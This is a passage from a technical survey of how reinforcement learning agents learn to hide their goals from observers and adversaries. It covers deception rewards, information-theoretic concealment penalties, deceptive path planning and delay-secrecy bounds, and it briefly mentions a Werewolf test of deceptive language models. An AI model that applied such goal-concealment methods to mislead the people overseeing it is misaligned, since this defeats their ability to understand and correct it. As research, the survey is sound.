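Better training can help the adversary at least as much as the team. Lowe and colleagues also trained ensembles, in which each side has several policies and picks one at random for each episode. In the physical deception task, they counted how many frames per episode the adversary spent at the target.

| | Team with a single policy | Team with an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
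| Adversary with a single policy | 4.25 | 4.10 |
| Adversary with an ensemble | 5.55 | 4.44 |

An ensemble increased the adversary's time at the target by an average of 0.82 frames when the adversary used it, and reduced that time by an average of 0.63 frames when the team used it. The ensemble therefore made more difference for the adversary, whereas the choice between MADDPG and DDPG made more difference for the team. These figures don't measure any change in how well the team reached the target.

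Successful hiding also makes learning harder for the observer. In Aitchison and colleagues' game, blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against a red player trained to deceive, although it eventually did as well as before. The outcome also varied more between runs, with the confidence interval for red's score widening from ±0.04 to ±0.58.

In an exact solution, each side needs a strategy that is safe against every opponent, and finding one can be harder for the uninformed side. With two possible targets, the informed player needs to track only one probability, while the uninformed player in Ghimire and colleagues' method tracks a separate number for each target and plans for the worst case. Their later, faster solver handles only the informed side, because the same mathematical structure is less useful for the uninformed side's problem. During training, however, an adversary needs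 only a good response to the team it currently faces, which can be much easier to find.

The hiding team also won more games than the adversary in all six pairings that *DiffFP* reports for its hidden-target game. The closest result was 50 wins to 18, with 32 draws. This may simply be because the rules favour the team, as the adversary wins only by intercepting the agent heading for the target. Hiding could still be harder to learn than seeking.

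Language models provide a different kind of counterexample. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which players with a secret role made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns. The other players judged honesty correctly only about 52% of the time. But the 31% figure counts deceptive statements whether or not anyone believed them, and WOLF relied on the speakers' own reports of whether they were being honest. Language models also start with abilities learned from human text, so the result is weak evidence about agents that have to discover concealment from a reward.

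### Hiding or teamwork?

DDPG also failed in a 2017 task with no adversary and nothing to hide. In this task, cooperative communication, a speaker is given which of three landmarks a listener should visit and has to signal this to the listener. The listener reached the right landmark in 84.0% of episodes with MADDPG, compared with 32.0% with DDPG. The DDPG speaker kept sending the same signal, and the listener went to the middle of the landmarks.

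Lowe and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent feedback. If the speaker sends the right signal but the listener moves the wrong way, the speaker loses reward for a good choice. Older policy-gradient methods could learn the task when the listener only had to identify the landmark in a single step. The difficulty came from learning the signal and the movement together over many steps.

Much of the asymmetry in physical deception may therefore come from teamwork. The adversary is a single learner, while the team has two or more agents that must find complementary roles. The claim that hiding is harder to learn than seeking holds best for separate agents that must coordinate using a reward that depends on how their opponent reacts. It doesn't follow that hiding is harder for a single agent, or for a team rewarded directly for hiding. Training one network to control both team agents against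 the same adversary would remove most of the coordination problem, and any remaining difficulty would be better evidence about hiding itself.

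## Which changes to training help the team learn to hide?

Rewarding the team first for covering the landmarks, then adding a reward for deception, worked, while the deception reward alone had failed. Extra rewards for exploration and for helping teammates have also raised scores. It is less clear whether any of these changes makes a team better at hiding, because some experiments used a fixed adversary and others reported only a single combined score.

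### Cover first, deceive later

Ghiya and Sycara trained their agents in two stages. At first the agents received only a coverage reward. The program matched each agent with a different landmark and gave a higher reward the closer the matched pairs were. Once the agents covered the landmarks reliably, the researchers gradually added the deception reward, which rises with the adversary's distance from the target:

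reward = (1 − w) · coverage + w · deception.

The deception weight w was 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the experiment.

The coverage reward removes the main obstacle to learning the decoy role. An agent moving towards the decoy gets more reward with every step, however the adversary reacts. The reward also doesn't depend on which landmark is the target, so a team that maximises it reveals nothing about the target.

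All the team agents shared one neural network. It treats agents and landmarks as nodes of a graph and combines information about them using attention, a weighted average whose weights the network learns. The output is the same size for any number of landmarks, which makes it easier to move a trained network to a larger team. The agents could also send messages, which the 2017 game did not allow, and this made it easier for them to agree on who goes where.

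The scripted adversary headed for the landmark with the closest team agent. The table shows averages over 30 episodes. The team covered the landmarks at a step if its matching distance was at most 0.1.

| Team | Deception weight | Steps with landmarks covered | Adversary's choices of the target | Adversary's distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.1 | 38.5 | 19.8 | 0.77 |
| 2 agents | 0.2 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 0.76 |
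| 2 agents | 0.3 | 29.2 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 agents | 0.4 | 14.4 | 11.6 | 0.85 |
| 3 agents | 0.1 | 37.4 | 11.3 | 0.93 |
| 3 agents | 0.2 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 0.97 |
| 3 agents | 0.3 | 28.8 | 9.3 | 0.94 |
| 3 agents | 0.4 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0.94 |

Ghiya and Sycara don't define what counts as a choice of the target. They probably counted each step at which the script selected the target landmark, because they report each figure as an average with a spread, as they do for the steps of coverage. The episodes must have been longer than the usual 25 steps, since the teams covered the landmarks for up to 38.5 steps on average.

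Raising the deception weight from 0.1 to 0.4 made the adversary choose the target about 40% less often in the two-agent game, but its average distance from the target rose by only 0.08. If the published spreads are standard deviations across the 30 episodes, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. With three agents, the distance hardly changed. The adversary chose the target less often in the three-agent game than in the two-agent game at every weight, partly because it had two decoys to choose from instead of one.

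The harm to coverage is much clearer. At a weight of 0.4, the two-agent team's average matching distance rose from 0.14 to 0.70, with a spread of 1.61, which suggests that the agents strayed far from the landmarks in a few episodes. At 0.5, training failed altogether. A weight of 0.3 looks like the best compromise, since it cut the adversary's choices of the target against the two-agent team to 14.5 and kept most of the coverage. The tables don't include a team trained on coverage alone, so they don't show how much the second stage added.

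### Stopping short of the target

The next table shows how much the team gains or loses in the one-move game, with landmarks 1 unit apart, when the agent at the target stands 0.1 units off it to fool the script. It uses the maintained code's rewards and compares the scripted adversary with one that has learned the team's habit.

| Team's behaviour | Against the script | Against an adversary that knows the habit |
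|---|---|---|
| Covers both landmarks exactly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always stops 0.1 short of the target | 0.9 | −0.1 |

When the agents cover both landmarks exactly, the script faces a tie, and the table is based on the assumption that it picks at random. Stopping short breaks the tie in the team's favour, but an adversary that knows the habit can go to the landmark whose agent stands farther away. If the team doesn't know which adversary it faces, stopping short is worthwhile only if the chance of facing the script is above 60%.

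In this simple game, exact coverage is the best possible concealment. The team therefore learned to hide during the coverage stage, and the deception stage then trained it to mislead one particular opponent. Ghiya and Sycara also tried an adversary that learns, but they report results only for the scripted one and leave further tests to future work. The team might do better against a learning adversary if training stopped after the coverage stage.

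Staged training also requires the researchers to know the solution in advance. They could reward coverage because they knew that covering the landmarks hides the target. In a game where nobody knows what good concealment looks like, researchers may have no such reward to start training with.

### Larger teams and more noise

A curriculum can also start with a small team and move on to larger ones. *KnowRU* (2021) reused policies from the usual game, with two agents and one adversary, to train three agents against two adversaries and four against three. It uses distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an old network's outputs. Starting from the old networks without distillation brought no clear improvement over MADDPG in some other tasks, which *KnowRU* attributes to overfitting. But *KnowRU* evaluates its teams by reward, so its results are weak evidence about hiding.

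In *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning*, Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023) added random errors to the agents' rewards, observations or actions, and raised the noise level each time the agents succeeded. In physical deception with two team agents, teams trained with this curriculum could cope with more noise than teams trained in the ordinary way. Teams usually tolerated less of each kind of noise when two kinds were combined.

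This is evidence of robustness, but not of better hiding. Agrawal and colleagues counted training as successful if the team's success rate was above 90%, and their results for this game don't include the adversary's success rate. If success means reaching the target, as in the 2017 experiment, a team could exceed 90% without hiding its goal.

### Rewards for exploring together

A team may fail to hide because its agents rarely try going to different landmarks at the same time. Exploration rewards address this by encouraging agents to try unfamiliar behaviour. If each agent explores separately, though, the team can waste time on combinations of behaviour from which it learns little.

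Aydeniz and colleagues designed a reward, called counterfactual conditional likelihood, that takes the other agents into account. It compares an agent's current observation with the one it had a step earlier, which stands in for what it would observe if it had done nothing:

r̂ᵢ = log p(oᵢ | o₋ᵢ) − log p(õᵢ | o₋ᵢ).

Here oᵢ is agent i's current observation, õᵢ is its previous one, and o₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' current observations. The value is positive if the agent's current observation is more likely than its previous one, given what the others currently observe.

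The program estimates these likelihoods from its memory of the episode:

1. A fixed random network compresses each observation to four numbers, and the program joins the agents' numbers into one description of the team.
2. The program finds how far it must search in memory to reach the k-th most similar description of the team. It does this for both the actual observation and the substitute, and keeps the larger distance.
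3. Within that distance, it counts agent i's own remembered observations. Let n be the number near the current observation and m the number near the previous one.
4. It calculates rᵢ = ψ(n + 1) − ψ(m + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm.
5. It reverses the sign of rᵢ, applies the function ln(1 + eˣ) to make the result positive, and caps it at 5.

The change of sign in the last step makes the final reward favour moves to less familiar positions, although Aydeniz and colleagues say that it favours observations consistent with the team's behaviour. Suppose 4 remembered observations are close to the agent's current one and 9 are close to its previous one. Then rᵢ is −0.75, and the agent receives a reward of 1.13. If the counts are swapped, it receives only 0.39. Aydeniz and colleagues explain this step as a way to keep the reward positive and stable, but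 ln(1 + eˣ) is positive without any change of sign.

An experiment in physical deception compared the counterfactual reward with a simpler one that ignores teammates. The simpler reward is log(d + 1), where d is the distance from the agent's current observation to its k-th nearest earlier one. Over 10 runs, teams scored higher with the counterfactual reward than with the simpler one, and highest with a mixture of the two. The adversary was also learning, so the gain did not come from exploiting a fixed opponent.

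But the paper shows the result only as a learning curve of team reward. It doesn't report how often the adversary reached the target or describe a team trained without an exploration reward. The experiment is therefore evidence that one exploration reward works better than another in a modified version of the game. Neither reward depends on how much the adversary can infer, unlike a bonus based on what other players believe.

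### An earlier reward for helping teammates

Fayad and Ibrahim had already combined exploration with a term for helping teammates in 2021. They chose one agent as the influencer and trained it to reduce

F = average over teammates of E[(Q̂ᵢ − yᵢ)²].

Q̂ᵢ predicts how valuable teammate i's behaviour would become if the influencer kept repeating its current action, and yᵢ is the value the teammate's critic is learning to match. A small F means the teammate is close to its learning target, so the influencer has an incentive to help the teammate learn.

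The influencer received an exploration bonus for unfamiliar combinations of observations and actions. Its teammates received a penalty for departing from their current policies, but the penalty shrank when the influencer tried something new. In physical deception, this could encourage one agent to try the decoy while the other changes its route.

Against a MADDPG adversary, these additions helped the team hide its goal, but they helped it more with reaching the target. Compared with plain DDPG, the team's rate of reaching the target rose by 26.3 points, and the adversary's fell by 13.9.

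A MADDPG team still had a slightly larger gap. The comparison with DDPG also favors the new rewards, because the influence term uses all the agents' observations and actions during training. Plain DDPG lacks this information, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information.

### Predicting how the others will react

A more direct approach is to give each agent a forecast of its actions' consequences. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (Martinez, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that learn alone, without a central critic or messages. Its method, CASTLE, uses world models, networks that predict how a situation will develop.

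To train the main prediction network, the researchers restarted the simulator from saved positions and tried each of an agent's five actions. They ran each action four times, for five steps each time, while the other players followed policies from a stored collection. The network learned to predict the average outcome, including distances and rewards. A team agent can therefore use it to estimate how the adversary will respond to a step towards the decoy, instead of working this out from noisy rewards.

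During the main training, these forecasts adjust the probability π(k) of choosing action k:

π(k) ∝ π₀(k) · exp(α · u(k)).

Here π₀ is the agent's policy without the forecasts, u(k) is a learned score for the predicted consequences, and α sets how much that score counts. The program lowers α from 0.1 to 0 over 244 updates, so the forecasts guide early learning and then stop affecting the agent's choice directly. In the physical deception task, versions without the forecasts or with a constant α leveled off early, while the full method kept improving.

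CASTLE's final advantage was small. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100, Martinez and colleagues report 105.81 for CASTLE, 105.48 for the best alternative (the world-model method Dreamer), and 100.34 for agents that each ran PPO alone. CASTLE's lead over Dreamer is about 0.04 units of reward per episode, which could be chance given the variation across 30 runs. Its lead over plain PPO is about 0.63 units and is much less likely to be chance.

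A version whose forecasts came only from two other games, a chase and a covering task, scored 105.19. Neither game has a hidden target, so most of the benefit seems to come from general knowledge of movement and coordination.

The way the score combines results also makes hiding hard to assess. All three players appear to learn during the test, and the paper doesn't report the team's results separately from the adversary's. The expert's raw score is −1.75 per episode. A team that hides well should earn a positive reward, so the total probably includes the adversary's negative reward. If the total is one team reward plus the adversary's, the adversary's distance cancels out and the score measures only how close the team came to the target.

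### Fixed opponents and better estimates

Another approach is to make the team's value estimates more accurate. Many methods assume that agents will choose the joint action with the highest estimated value. Because estimates contain errors, the highest one is often too high. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces that estimate with a weighted average over joint actions that differ from the apparent best in at most one agent's choice. Actions whose predicted effects are similar to those of the apparent best get more weight.

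Li and colleagues added this average to three existing methods, ran each five times, and reported faster learning and better final results in physical deception. MATD3, the earlier successor to MADDPG, targets the same kind of error.

The opponent in the *QSIM* experiment was probably fixed. The three methods require a shared team reward, so they can't train an adversary with opposing interests as part of the team. Li and colleagues also used software from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). In its version of the game, the adversary was pretrained with the other two players using MADDPG for 25,000 episodes, and its policy was then kept fixed.

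A fixed adversary makes training easier, but it also lets the team exploit any flaw in the adversary's policy, much as Ghiya and Sycara's agents did by stopping short. Higher reward against a fixed adversary could come from better hiding or from a trick that a learning adversary would soon detect.

Simplifying the central critic seems to make little difference. Jensen and Goppelsroeder limited each critic to a small number of nearby agents and found no significant difference from MADDPG's results, even as the team grew. Their version learned slightly faster on average.

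Tuning the training settings may not be enough to fix a team that fails to learn. In *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, agents in this game learned no effective policies even after an extensive search over those settings. The paper attributes the failure to MADDPG itself, but MADDPG teams succeeded in both the 2017 experiment and Google's replication, so a difference in the code or the set-up is a more likely cause.

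## Can an agent learn to hide its goal with no adversary to train against?

A single agent can learn to hide its goal without training against an adversary, if the training penalises behaviour that reveals the goal. Strouse and colleagues measured how much the behaviour reveals without modelling an observer. Other researchers simulate an observer and train the agent to keep it uncertain about the goal. Both approaches avoid the changing opponent that makes physical deception hard to learn. But they reward the agent based on what an observer could infer rather than where a real adversary goes, and a test with a pursuing adversary showed that this difference matters.

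### A penalty for giving the goal away

In Strouse and colleagues' setting, each episode starts with a randomly chosen goal that the agent knows and the observer doesn't. The agent trains alone, and the observer appears only afterwards.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Its unit here is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question at even odds, so an agent with two equally likely goals has one bit to hide. The penalty uses the information that the agent's action A carries about its goal G in a given state S, written I(A; G | S). The agent maximises

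J = E[r] + β · I(A; G | S),

where E[r] is its expected reward. A positive β trains the agent to signal its goal, and a negative β trains it to hide the goal.

To calculate the information, the program compares the agent's policy for its actual goal, π_g, with a goal-blind base policy, π₀. The base policy is the average of the agent's policies over all goals, weighted by the probability ρ(g) of each goal:

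π₀(a | s) = Σ ρ(g) · π_g(a | s).

This is what an observer who knew the agent's habits but not its goal would expect it to do. The information is then the average, over the goals and states that the agent encounters, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies:

KL(π_g ‖ π₀) = Σ π_g(a | s) · log₂[π_g(a | s) / π₀(a | s)].

The divergence is zero if the agent acts the same way for every goal, and it grows as the policies separate.

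### One state and two goals

Suppose the two possible goals are at the top left and top right, and the agent is midway between them. When its goal is on the left, it goes left 80% of the time and up 20% of the time. When its goal is on the right, it does the mirror image. The base policy is therefore left 40%, right 40% and up 20%, and the divergence is

0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.2) = 0.8 bits.

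A step to the side reveals the goal completely and a step up reveals nothing, so the agent gives away its one bit 80% of the time. With β = −0.025, this reduces its reward by 0.02. The table gives the same calculation for other policies.

| Policy when the goal is on the left (mirrored for the right) | Information | Observer's best guess is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always up | 0 bits | 50% |
| Left 75%, right 25% | 0.19 bits | 75% |
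| Left 30%, up 70% | 0.30 bits | 65% |
| Left 80%, up 20% | 0.80 bits | 90% |
| Always left | 1 bit | 100% |

The policy that goes left 75% of the time and right 25% has a smaller penalty than the one that goes left 30% and up 70%, yet it makes the goal easier to guess. So minimising information does not always maximise the observer's errors, though Strouse and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent in a simple two-goal problem. The equivalence holds for a single observation but can fail for an average over several possible observations. The penalty gives little weight to frequent small hints and a lot to occasional complete giveaways, which may not suit the game the agent will eventually play.

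### How the agent learns from the penalty

The agent updates its policy after each step t in the direction

∇J = Aₜ · ∇log π_g(aₜ | sₜ) + β · ∇KL(π_g ‖ π₀).

Here the advantage Aₜ is the return the agent obtained from step t onwards minus the return it expected. Both returns use the modified reward r + β · KL, so they already include the penalty.

The first term steers the agent towards states that bring reward without forcing it to reveal much about its goal later. The second makes its policies for different goals more alike in its present state. The agent needs both terms because its policy determines which states it reaches and how much it reveals in each. It can estimate both from its own episodes, without a model of the environment or the observer.

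The penalty applies at every step, even if earlier steps have made the goal obvious. On a 5-by-5 grid with the goals in the top corners, an agent that starts in the middle of the bottom row is six steps from either goal.

- If the agent always goes up first, its four steps up are the same for both goals and cost nothing. Its two steps to the side cost 1 bit each, for a total of 2 bits.
- If it always goes to the side first, all six steps cost 1 bit each. Even its steps up the edge count, because in those squares it would be heading across the grid if it had the other goal.

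The two routes earn the same reward, so the agent learns to go up first because of the penalty. The penalty alone is enough for it to learn to reveal its goal late, whereas in Hexner's game the best moment to reveal the goal has to be calculated.

Strouse and colleagues also tested a penalty on I(S; G), the information that the agent's positions carry about its goal. This penalty suits an observer who can see where the agent is but not which action it chose. Its drawback is that the program must count how often the agent visits each state for each goal. In the grid, where every action has a predictable result, the two penalties produced similar behaviour.

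### Two tests with a real observer

The grid experiment used the layout above, with random starting squares, a reward of 1 for the right corner and −1 for the wrong one. Strouse and colleagues trained five agents at each of three values of β (0.025, 0 and −0.025). They then froze the agents and trained ten observers against each one, keeping the best. The observers had memory and saw the agent's positions and actions.

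Observers took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the agent had trained to hide it than when it had trained to share it. The hiding agents also beat the observer to the goal more often, by a similar margin. Agents with ordinary training (β = 0) fell in between, closer to the sharing agents, so more than half of the 30% difference is a gain over ordinary training. The test was fairly demanding because it used the best of ten observers, although each observer faced an agent that could no longer adapt.

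In the grid, the agent could hide its goal by choosing among equally short routes, but in the second experiment it had to take a longer one. Each player needed a key to open one of two doors and could pick up only one key per episode. The agent could take the key for its own door, which revealed its goal, or walk farther to a master key that opened both. The observer started closer to the doors, so an agent that revealed its goal at once would lose the race.

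Without the penalty, the agent never took the master key, and the observer won or tied in nearly every episode. With β = −0.25, ten times the strength used in the grid, the agent learned to take the longer route on about half of what the paper calls "initializations", and the observer then won or tied much less than half the time. "Initializations" could mean the agent's three starting positions or separate training runs. If it means training runs, the method found the better strategy only about half the time.

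So an agent can learn to give up reward in training to gain an advantage over an opponent it has never met. But someone has to choose β, because an agent that trains alone gets no signal about how much secrecy will help. The experimenters used a different value for each game.

Strouse and colleagues ran both tests with a single agent and did not try the penalty on a team. For a team, the penalty would have to cover the agents' joint behaviour. Suppose one agent picks a landmark at random, and its teammate joins it if A is the target but goes to the other landmark if B is. Each agent visits both landmarks equally often whatever the target, so separate penalties would be zero, even though the pair's positions together reveal the target. A joint penalty would be above zero in this case. It would be zero for a team that covers both landmarks in the same way whichever is the target, so it should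 favour that solution, which teams in physical deception find hard to learn.

### How a modelled observer infers a goal

Goal recognition is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. A common approach is to assume that agents travel efficiently, so a goal becomes less likely if the agent has strayed from an efficient route to it.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, measure the waste with Q-functions, which estimate how good each action is for each candidate goal g:

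Δ_g = Σ [Q_g(s, a) − max Q_g(s, a′)].

The sum runs over the steps the observer has seen. Each term is the value the agent lost by taking action a instead of the best action for goal g. If the agent has behaved perfectly for g, then Δ_g is 0, and otherwise it is negative. A Boltzmann formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(g | behaviour) = P(g) · exp(Δ_g) / Σ P(g′) · exp(Δ_g′),

where P(g) is the probability of g before the agent moves. (The published formula leaves the starting probabilities out of the denominator, which makes no difference to the agent's choices if they are equal.)

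Suppose an agent on a grid has two equally likely goals. One is five squares up and five to the left, and the other is five squares up and five to the right. The agent moves three squares up and one to the left. All four steps are efficient for the left goal, so its Δ is 0. For the right goal, the step to the left adds two steps to the route, one to take it and one to undo it, so its Δ is −2. The observer's belief in the left goal is therefore 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

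That figure depends on the units of reward. If the penalty for each step were 0.1 instead of 1, the same movement would raise the observer's belief only to 0.55. How quickly the observer becomes confident is therefore an assumption of the model, and a real observer may be more or less cautious.

*Deceptive Path-Planning* uses a simpler measure, the cost difference:

costdif(g) = d(n, g) − d(s, g),

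where s is the starting point, n is the agent's current position and d is the cost of the cheapest route. The goal with the lowest cost difference is the most likely. In the example, it is 6 − 10 = −4 for the left goal and 8 − 10 = −2 for the right, again 2 apart. The two measures agree because the distance already travelled is the same for every goal and cancels out. Only the start and the current position matter, so a planner can calculate the observer's belief at every location before the agent sets off.

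### How far an agent can get before the observer knows

A path's last deceptive point is the last place where the real goal is not the observer's clear favourite. Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* gives a formula for how close to the goal that point can be. Take a false goal g′, and a point on the cheapest route between it and the real goal g where the two have equal cost differences. If that point is a distance R from g, it is d(g, g′) − R from g′, and so

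R − d(s, g) = d(g, g′) − R − d(s, g′),

which gives

R = ½ · [d(g, g′) + d(s, g) − d(s, g′)].

Once the agent is closer to its real goal than the smallest R over all the false goals, the observer considers the real goal the most likely, whatever route the agent took. This theorem assumes that the observer uses the cost-difference model, considers all goals equally likely at the start, and can see where the agent is.

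In the grid example, the goals are 10 steps from each other and from the start, so R is 5. The agent can keep the observer undecided for half the journey by going straight up. A false goal 4 steps from the real one and equally far from the start would reduce R to 2.

Masters and Sardina compared several kinds of route on 50 problems, using video-game maps with three extra candidate goals. The table shows the percentage of paths on which the real goal was not the clear favourite at different stages of the journey, up to the limit R.

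| Route | Average cost | 10% of the way | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route to the goal | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| To a false goal first, then to the real one | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cheapest route through a point at the limit R | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Same, but leaning towards the false goal | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| Same, but avoiding every revealing position | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

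Visiting a false goal first made the journey 74% longer. Avoiding every position that would reveal the real goal hid it just as well, with a route 15% longer than the shortest one. Computing that route took nearly 7,000 times as long as computing the shortest one, though the planner could save most of that time by calculating the observer's beliefs in advance.

These planners search a known map and do not learn. They also assume a naive observer who doesn't expect deception. An observer alert to deception would become suspicious as soon as the agent reached the false goal and kept going, while the naive observer would stay fooled almost until the end.

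### Keeping several goals plausible

Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model carries the idea over to reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. The program learns a separate Q-function for the real goal and for each false one.
2. At each step, it rules out actions that make no progress towards the real goal.
3. It stops considering false goals that the agent's route has already made implausible.
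4. For each remaining action, it calculates the probabilities that the model observer would give to the goals, and chooses the action that leaves the observer most uncertain.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ P(g) · log₂ P(g). Suppose the agent in the grid example has gone three squares up. Another step up would keep the odds even, with an entropy of 1 bit. A step to the left would change them to 0.88 and 0.12, with an entropy of 0.53 bits. The agent therefore goes up. (The paper's equation says "arg min", but its text describes choosing the action with the highest entropy.)

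The procedure's third step prevents dithering. Without it, the agent in one illustration zigzagged as it tried to keep every goal equally likely.

Liu and colleagues also tried an irrationality model, which rewards the agent for behaviour that makes little sense for any goal. To compare the methods, they averaged the probability of the most plausible false goal minus that of the real one. An honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16, and two versions of the irrationality model −0.13 and −0.009. All four scores are negative, so the real goal still looked more likely on average than the most plausible false one, even when the agent was deceptive. The most irrational agent hid its goal best, but some of its paths were more than four times as long as the honest route.

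They then showed parts of the paths to 69 people and told them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, people did little better than chance, even with the honest agent. The deceptive agents were harder to read on maps with five possible goals. On maps with three, after three quarters of the path, people identified the ambiguity model's goal more accurately than the honest agent's, by less than three percentage points. It is therefore less certain that the method fools suspicious people than that it fools the formula it was designed around.

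### Learning without a map

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) found that the ambiguity model fails when the agent has no model of the environment and must learn Q-values from experience. The ambiguity model needs accurate Q-values along the ambiguous route, but each Q-function comes from an agent that trains to reach one goal honestly. These agents mostly explore the direct routes to their own goals, so their estimates are poor between those routes, where the deceptive agent travels.

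Their alternative, DEAM, trains all the Q-functions together and uses the deceptive policy to choose actions during training. The agent therefore explores the places it will later visit, and every Q-function learns from every step. Early in training, the program chooses actions more randomly, because large errors in one Q-function could otherwise dominate the entropy calculation. DEAM also works when the agent can choose any speed and direction. It considers one action proposed by the policy for each candidate goal, instead of searching over all possible actions.

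DEAM's average path cost was about 1.1 times that of the best honest route, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity model when it also had to learn from experience. DEAM settled on a stable route after about 70% of its training, which lasted 2.4 or 3 million steps depending on the number of goals, while the ambiguity model had not settled by the end. The probability the observer gave the real goal didn't differ significantly between the two, so the improvement was mostly in efficiency. Some of the ambiguity model's apparent secrecy came from runs in which it never reached its goal.

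Another limitation of earlier planners is that they usually have to compute a new solution whenever the map changes. *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler, 2024) addresses this by training a policy that works from the agent's local surroundings on any weighted graph, a network of locations whose links take different amounts of effort to cross. A graph neural network processes those surroundings, so the same policy can work on graphs of different shapes and sizes. Bonuses in the reward replace the older planners' deception measures.

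All of these methods try to conceal a destination, which is different from making a route unpredictable. Savas, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, maximise the entropy of the agent's whole path while requiring it to earn a minimum reward. An agent that takes a random route to the only plausible destination would have high path entropy but hide nothing about where it is going. Path entropy would be low for an agent that always takes the same route past several possible goals, even though that could hide its goal well.

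### When ambiguity doesn't move the adversary

Lewis and Miller also tested their agents against a pirate that tries to capture the agent at its goal. The pirate estimates the probability of each goal and heads for the most likely one. The table gives the average capture rates in the grid environments.

| Agent | Captured |
|---|---|
| DEAM | 54.0% |
| Ambiguity model with a known map | 57.1% |
| Honest agent | 64.5% |
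| Ambiguity model learning from experience | 79.5% |

DEAM reduced captures by only 10.5 percentage points compared with an honest agent, which made no attempt to hide its goal, and the least efficient hider did much worse than the honest agent. Lewis and Miller identified two kinds of deception that wasted the agent's time. Sometimes the agent took a detour that lowered the pirate's confidence but didn't change which goal the pirate thought most likely, so the pirate kept going to the right place. At other times the pirate switched to a false goal, but that goal lay on its way to the real one.

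An agent that trains only to confuse an observer would not detect either problem, because it doesn't take the pirate's position into account. Training without an adversary also leaves an agent with fixed habits. Cao and colleagues found that existing deceptive planners fail against an observer that learns from their earlier journeys.

### How much delay buys how much secrecy

A lone agent usually has to take longer to reach its goal if it wants to hide it. *Delay-Predictability Tradeoffs in Reaching a Secret Goal* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2017) works out how much longer for an agent that moves along the links of a graph. The adversary sees every move and knows the agent's strategy, but not its goal or the outcomes of its random choices. It can guess the goal once, at any time up to the agent's arrival, and wins if it is right.

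Let Q(w) be the adversary's chance of winning when the agent hides as well as it can and takes at most w steps on average. The theorem applies to any connected graph whose links work in both directions. The graph has n locations, and its diameter d is the largest number of steps between any two of them. If c is the probability of the likeliest goal, w is at most n, and w − d is a positive even number, then

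max{1/(2w + 1), c} ≤ Q(w) ≤ 2nc/(w − d).

If all n locations are equally likely to be the goal, the upper limit becomes 2/(w − d). On a graph with 100 equally likely goals and a diameter of 4, an agent that allows itself 44 steps can hold the adversary's chance of success to 5%, and no strategy can get it below about 1.1%. The agent's risk is roughly inversely proportional to the time it spends, and the diameter is the only feature of the graph's shape that matters.

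The lower limit comes from an adversary that waits until the step when the agent is most likely to arrive, then guesses the agent's current location. If the average arrival time is at most w, some step must have an arrival probability of at least 1/(2w + 1). Otherwise, the arrivals would be so spread out that the average arrival time would exceed w.

For the upper limit, the agent uses a walk that visits every location and returns to its start in 2(n − 1) steps. It divides this walk into overlapping segments of w − d locations each, so that every location belongs to many segments. It then picks a random segment that contains its goal, travels to the start of that segment and follows it. Even if the agent announced the segment in advance, the adversary would have trouble telling which location on it was the goal.

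In a simulation on random graphs with 100 locations, the adversary's success fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the agent's delay. But the theorem becomes uninformative when one goal is much more likely than the rest. If the most likely goal in the example had a probability of 0.3, the upper limit would be 150%.

A lone agent is easiest to compare with a team on a graph where every location is one step from every other. The agent can pick k − 1 decoys and visit them and its goal in random order. This limits the adversary's chance of success to 1/k, but the agent takes about k/2 steps on average to reach the goal. In the one-move landmark game, k agents achieve the same 1/k by standing on k landmarks at once. The team avoids the delay, but it needs extra agents and they have to learn to coordinate.

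It is unclear how close learned concealment comes to these limits. Strouse and colleagues leave open when their information penalty would give the best trade-off between delay and secrecy.

### When the agent's moves go wrong

*Anonymous Stochastic Routing* (Erturk and Xu, 2020) extended the problem to an agent that can't fully control its movements. At each step, the agent reaches its intended location with probability 1 − ε and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. The adversary sees the whole route afterwards and has to identify which location on it was the goal.

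Their sharpest theorem is for a graph in which every location links to every other, with all goals equally likely. As the number of locations grows, and provided that w is greater than ε/[2(1 − ε)²] + 1, the lowest risk the agent can achieve approaches

1 / [2w − 1 − ε/((2w − 1)(1 − ε)²) − b],

where b is a correction no larger than the order of (ε/w)². Suppose nine moves in ten are random, so ε = 0.9, and the agent allows itself 50 steps on average. Leaving out the small correction, the adversary succeeds about 1.02% of the time, compared with 1.01% if the agent had perfect control.

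This much noise does surprisingly little harm because the agent can make deliberate moves look the same as accidental ones, so the accidents serve as decoys. To do this, it has to decide as it goes, taking account of the random moves that have already happened. This works better than choosing a list of locations in advance and trying until it reaches each one, which would take about ten attempts per planned stop. In 50 steps on average, the agent would have time for a list of only nine, and the adversary's chance of guessing the goal would be one in nine, or 11%. Erturk and Xu also give less exact limits for large graphs with fewer links.

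### The cost in accuracy

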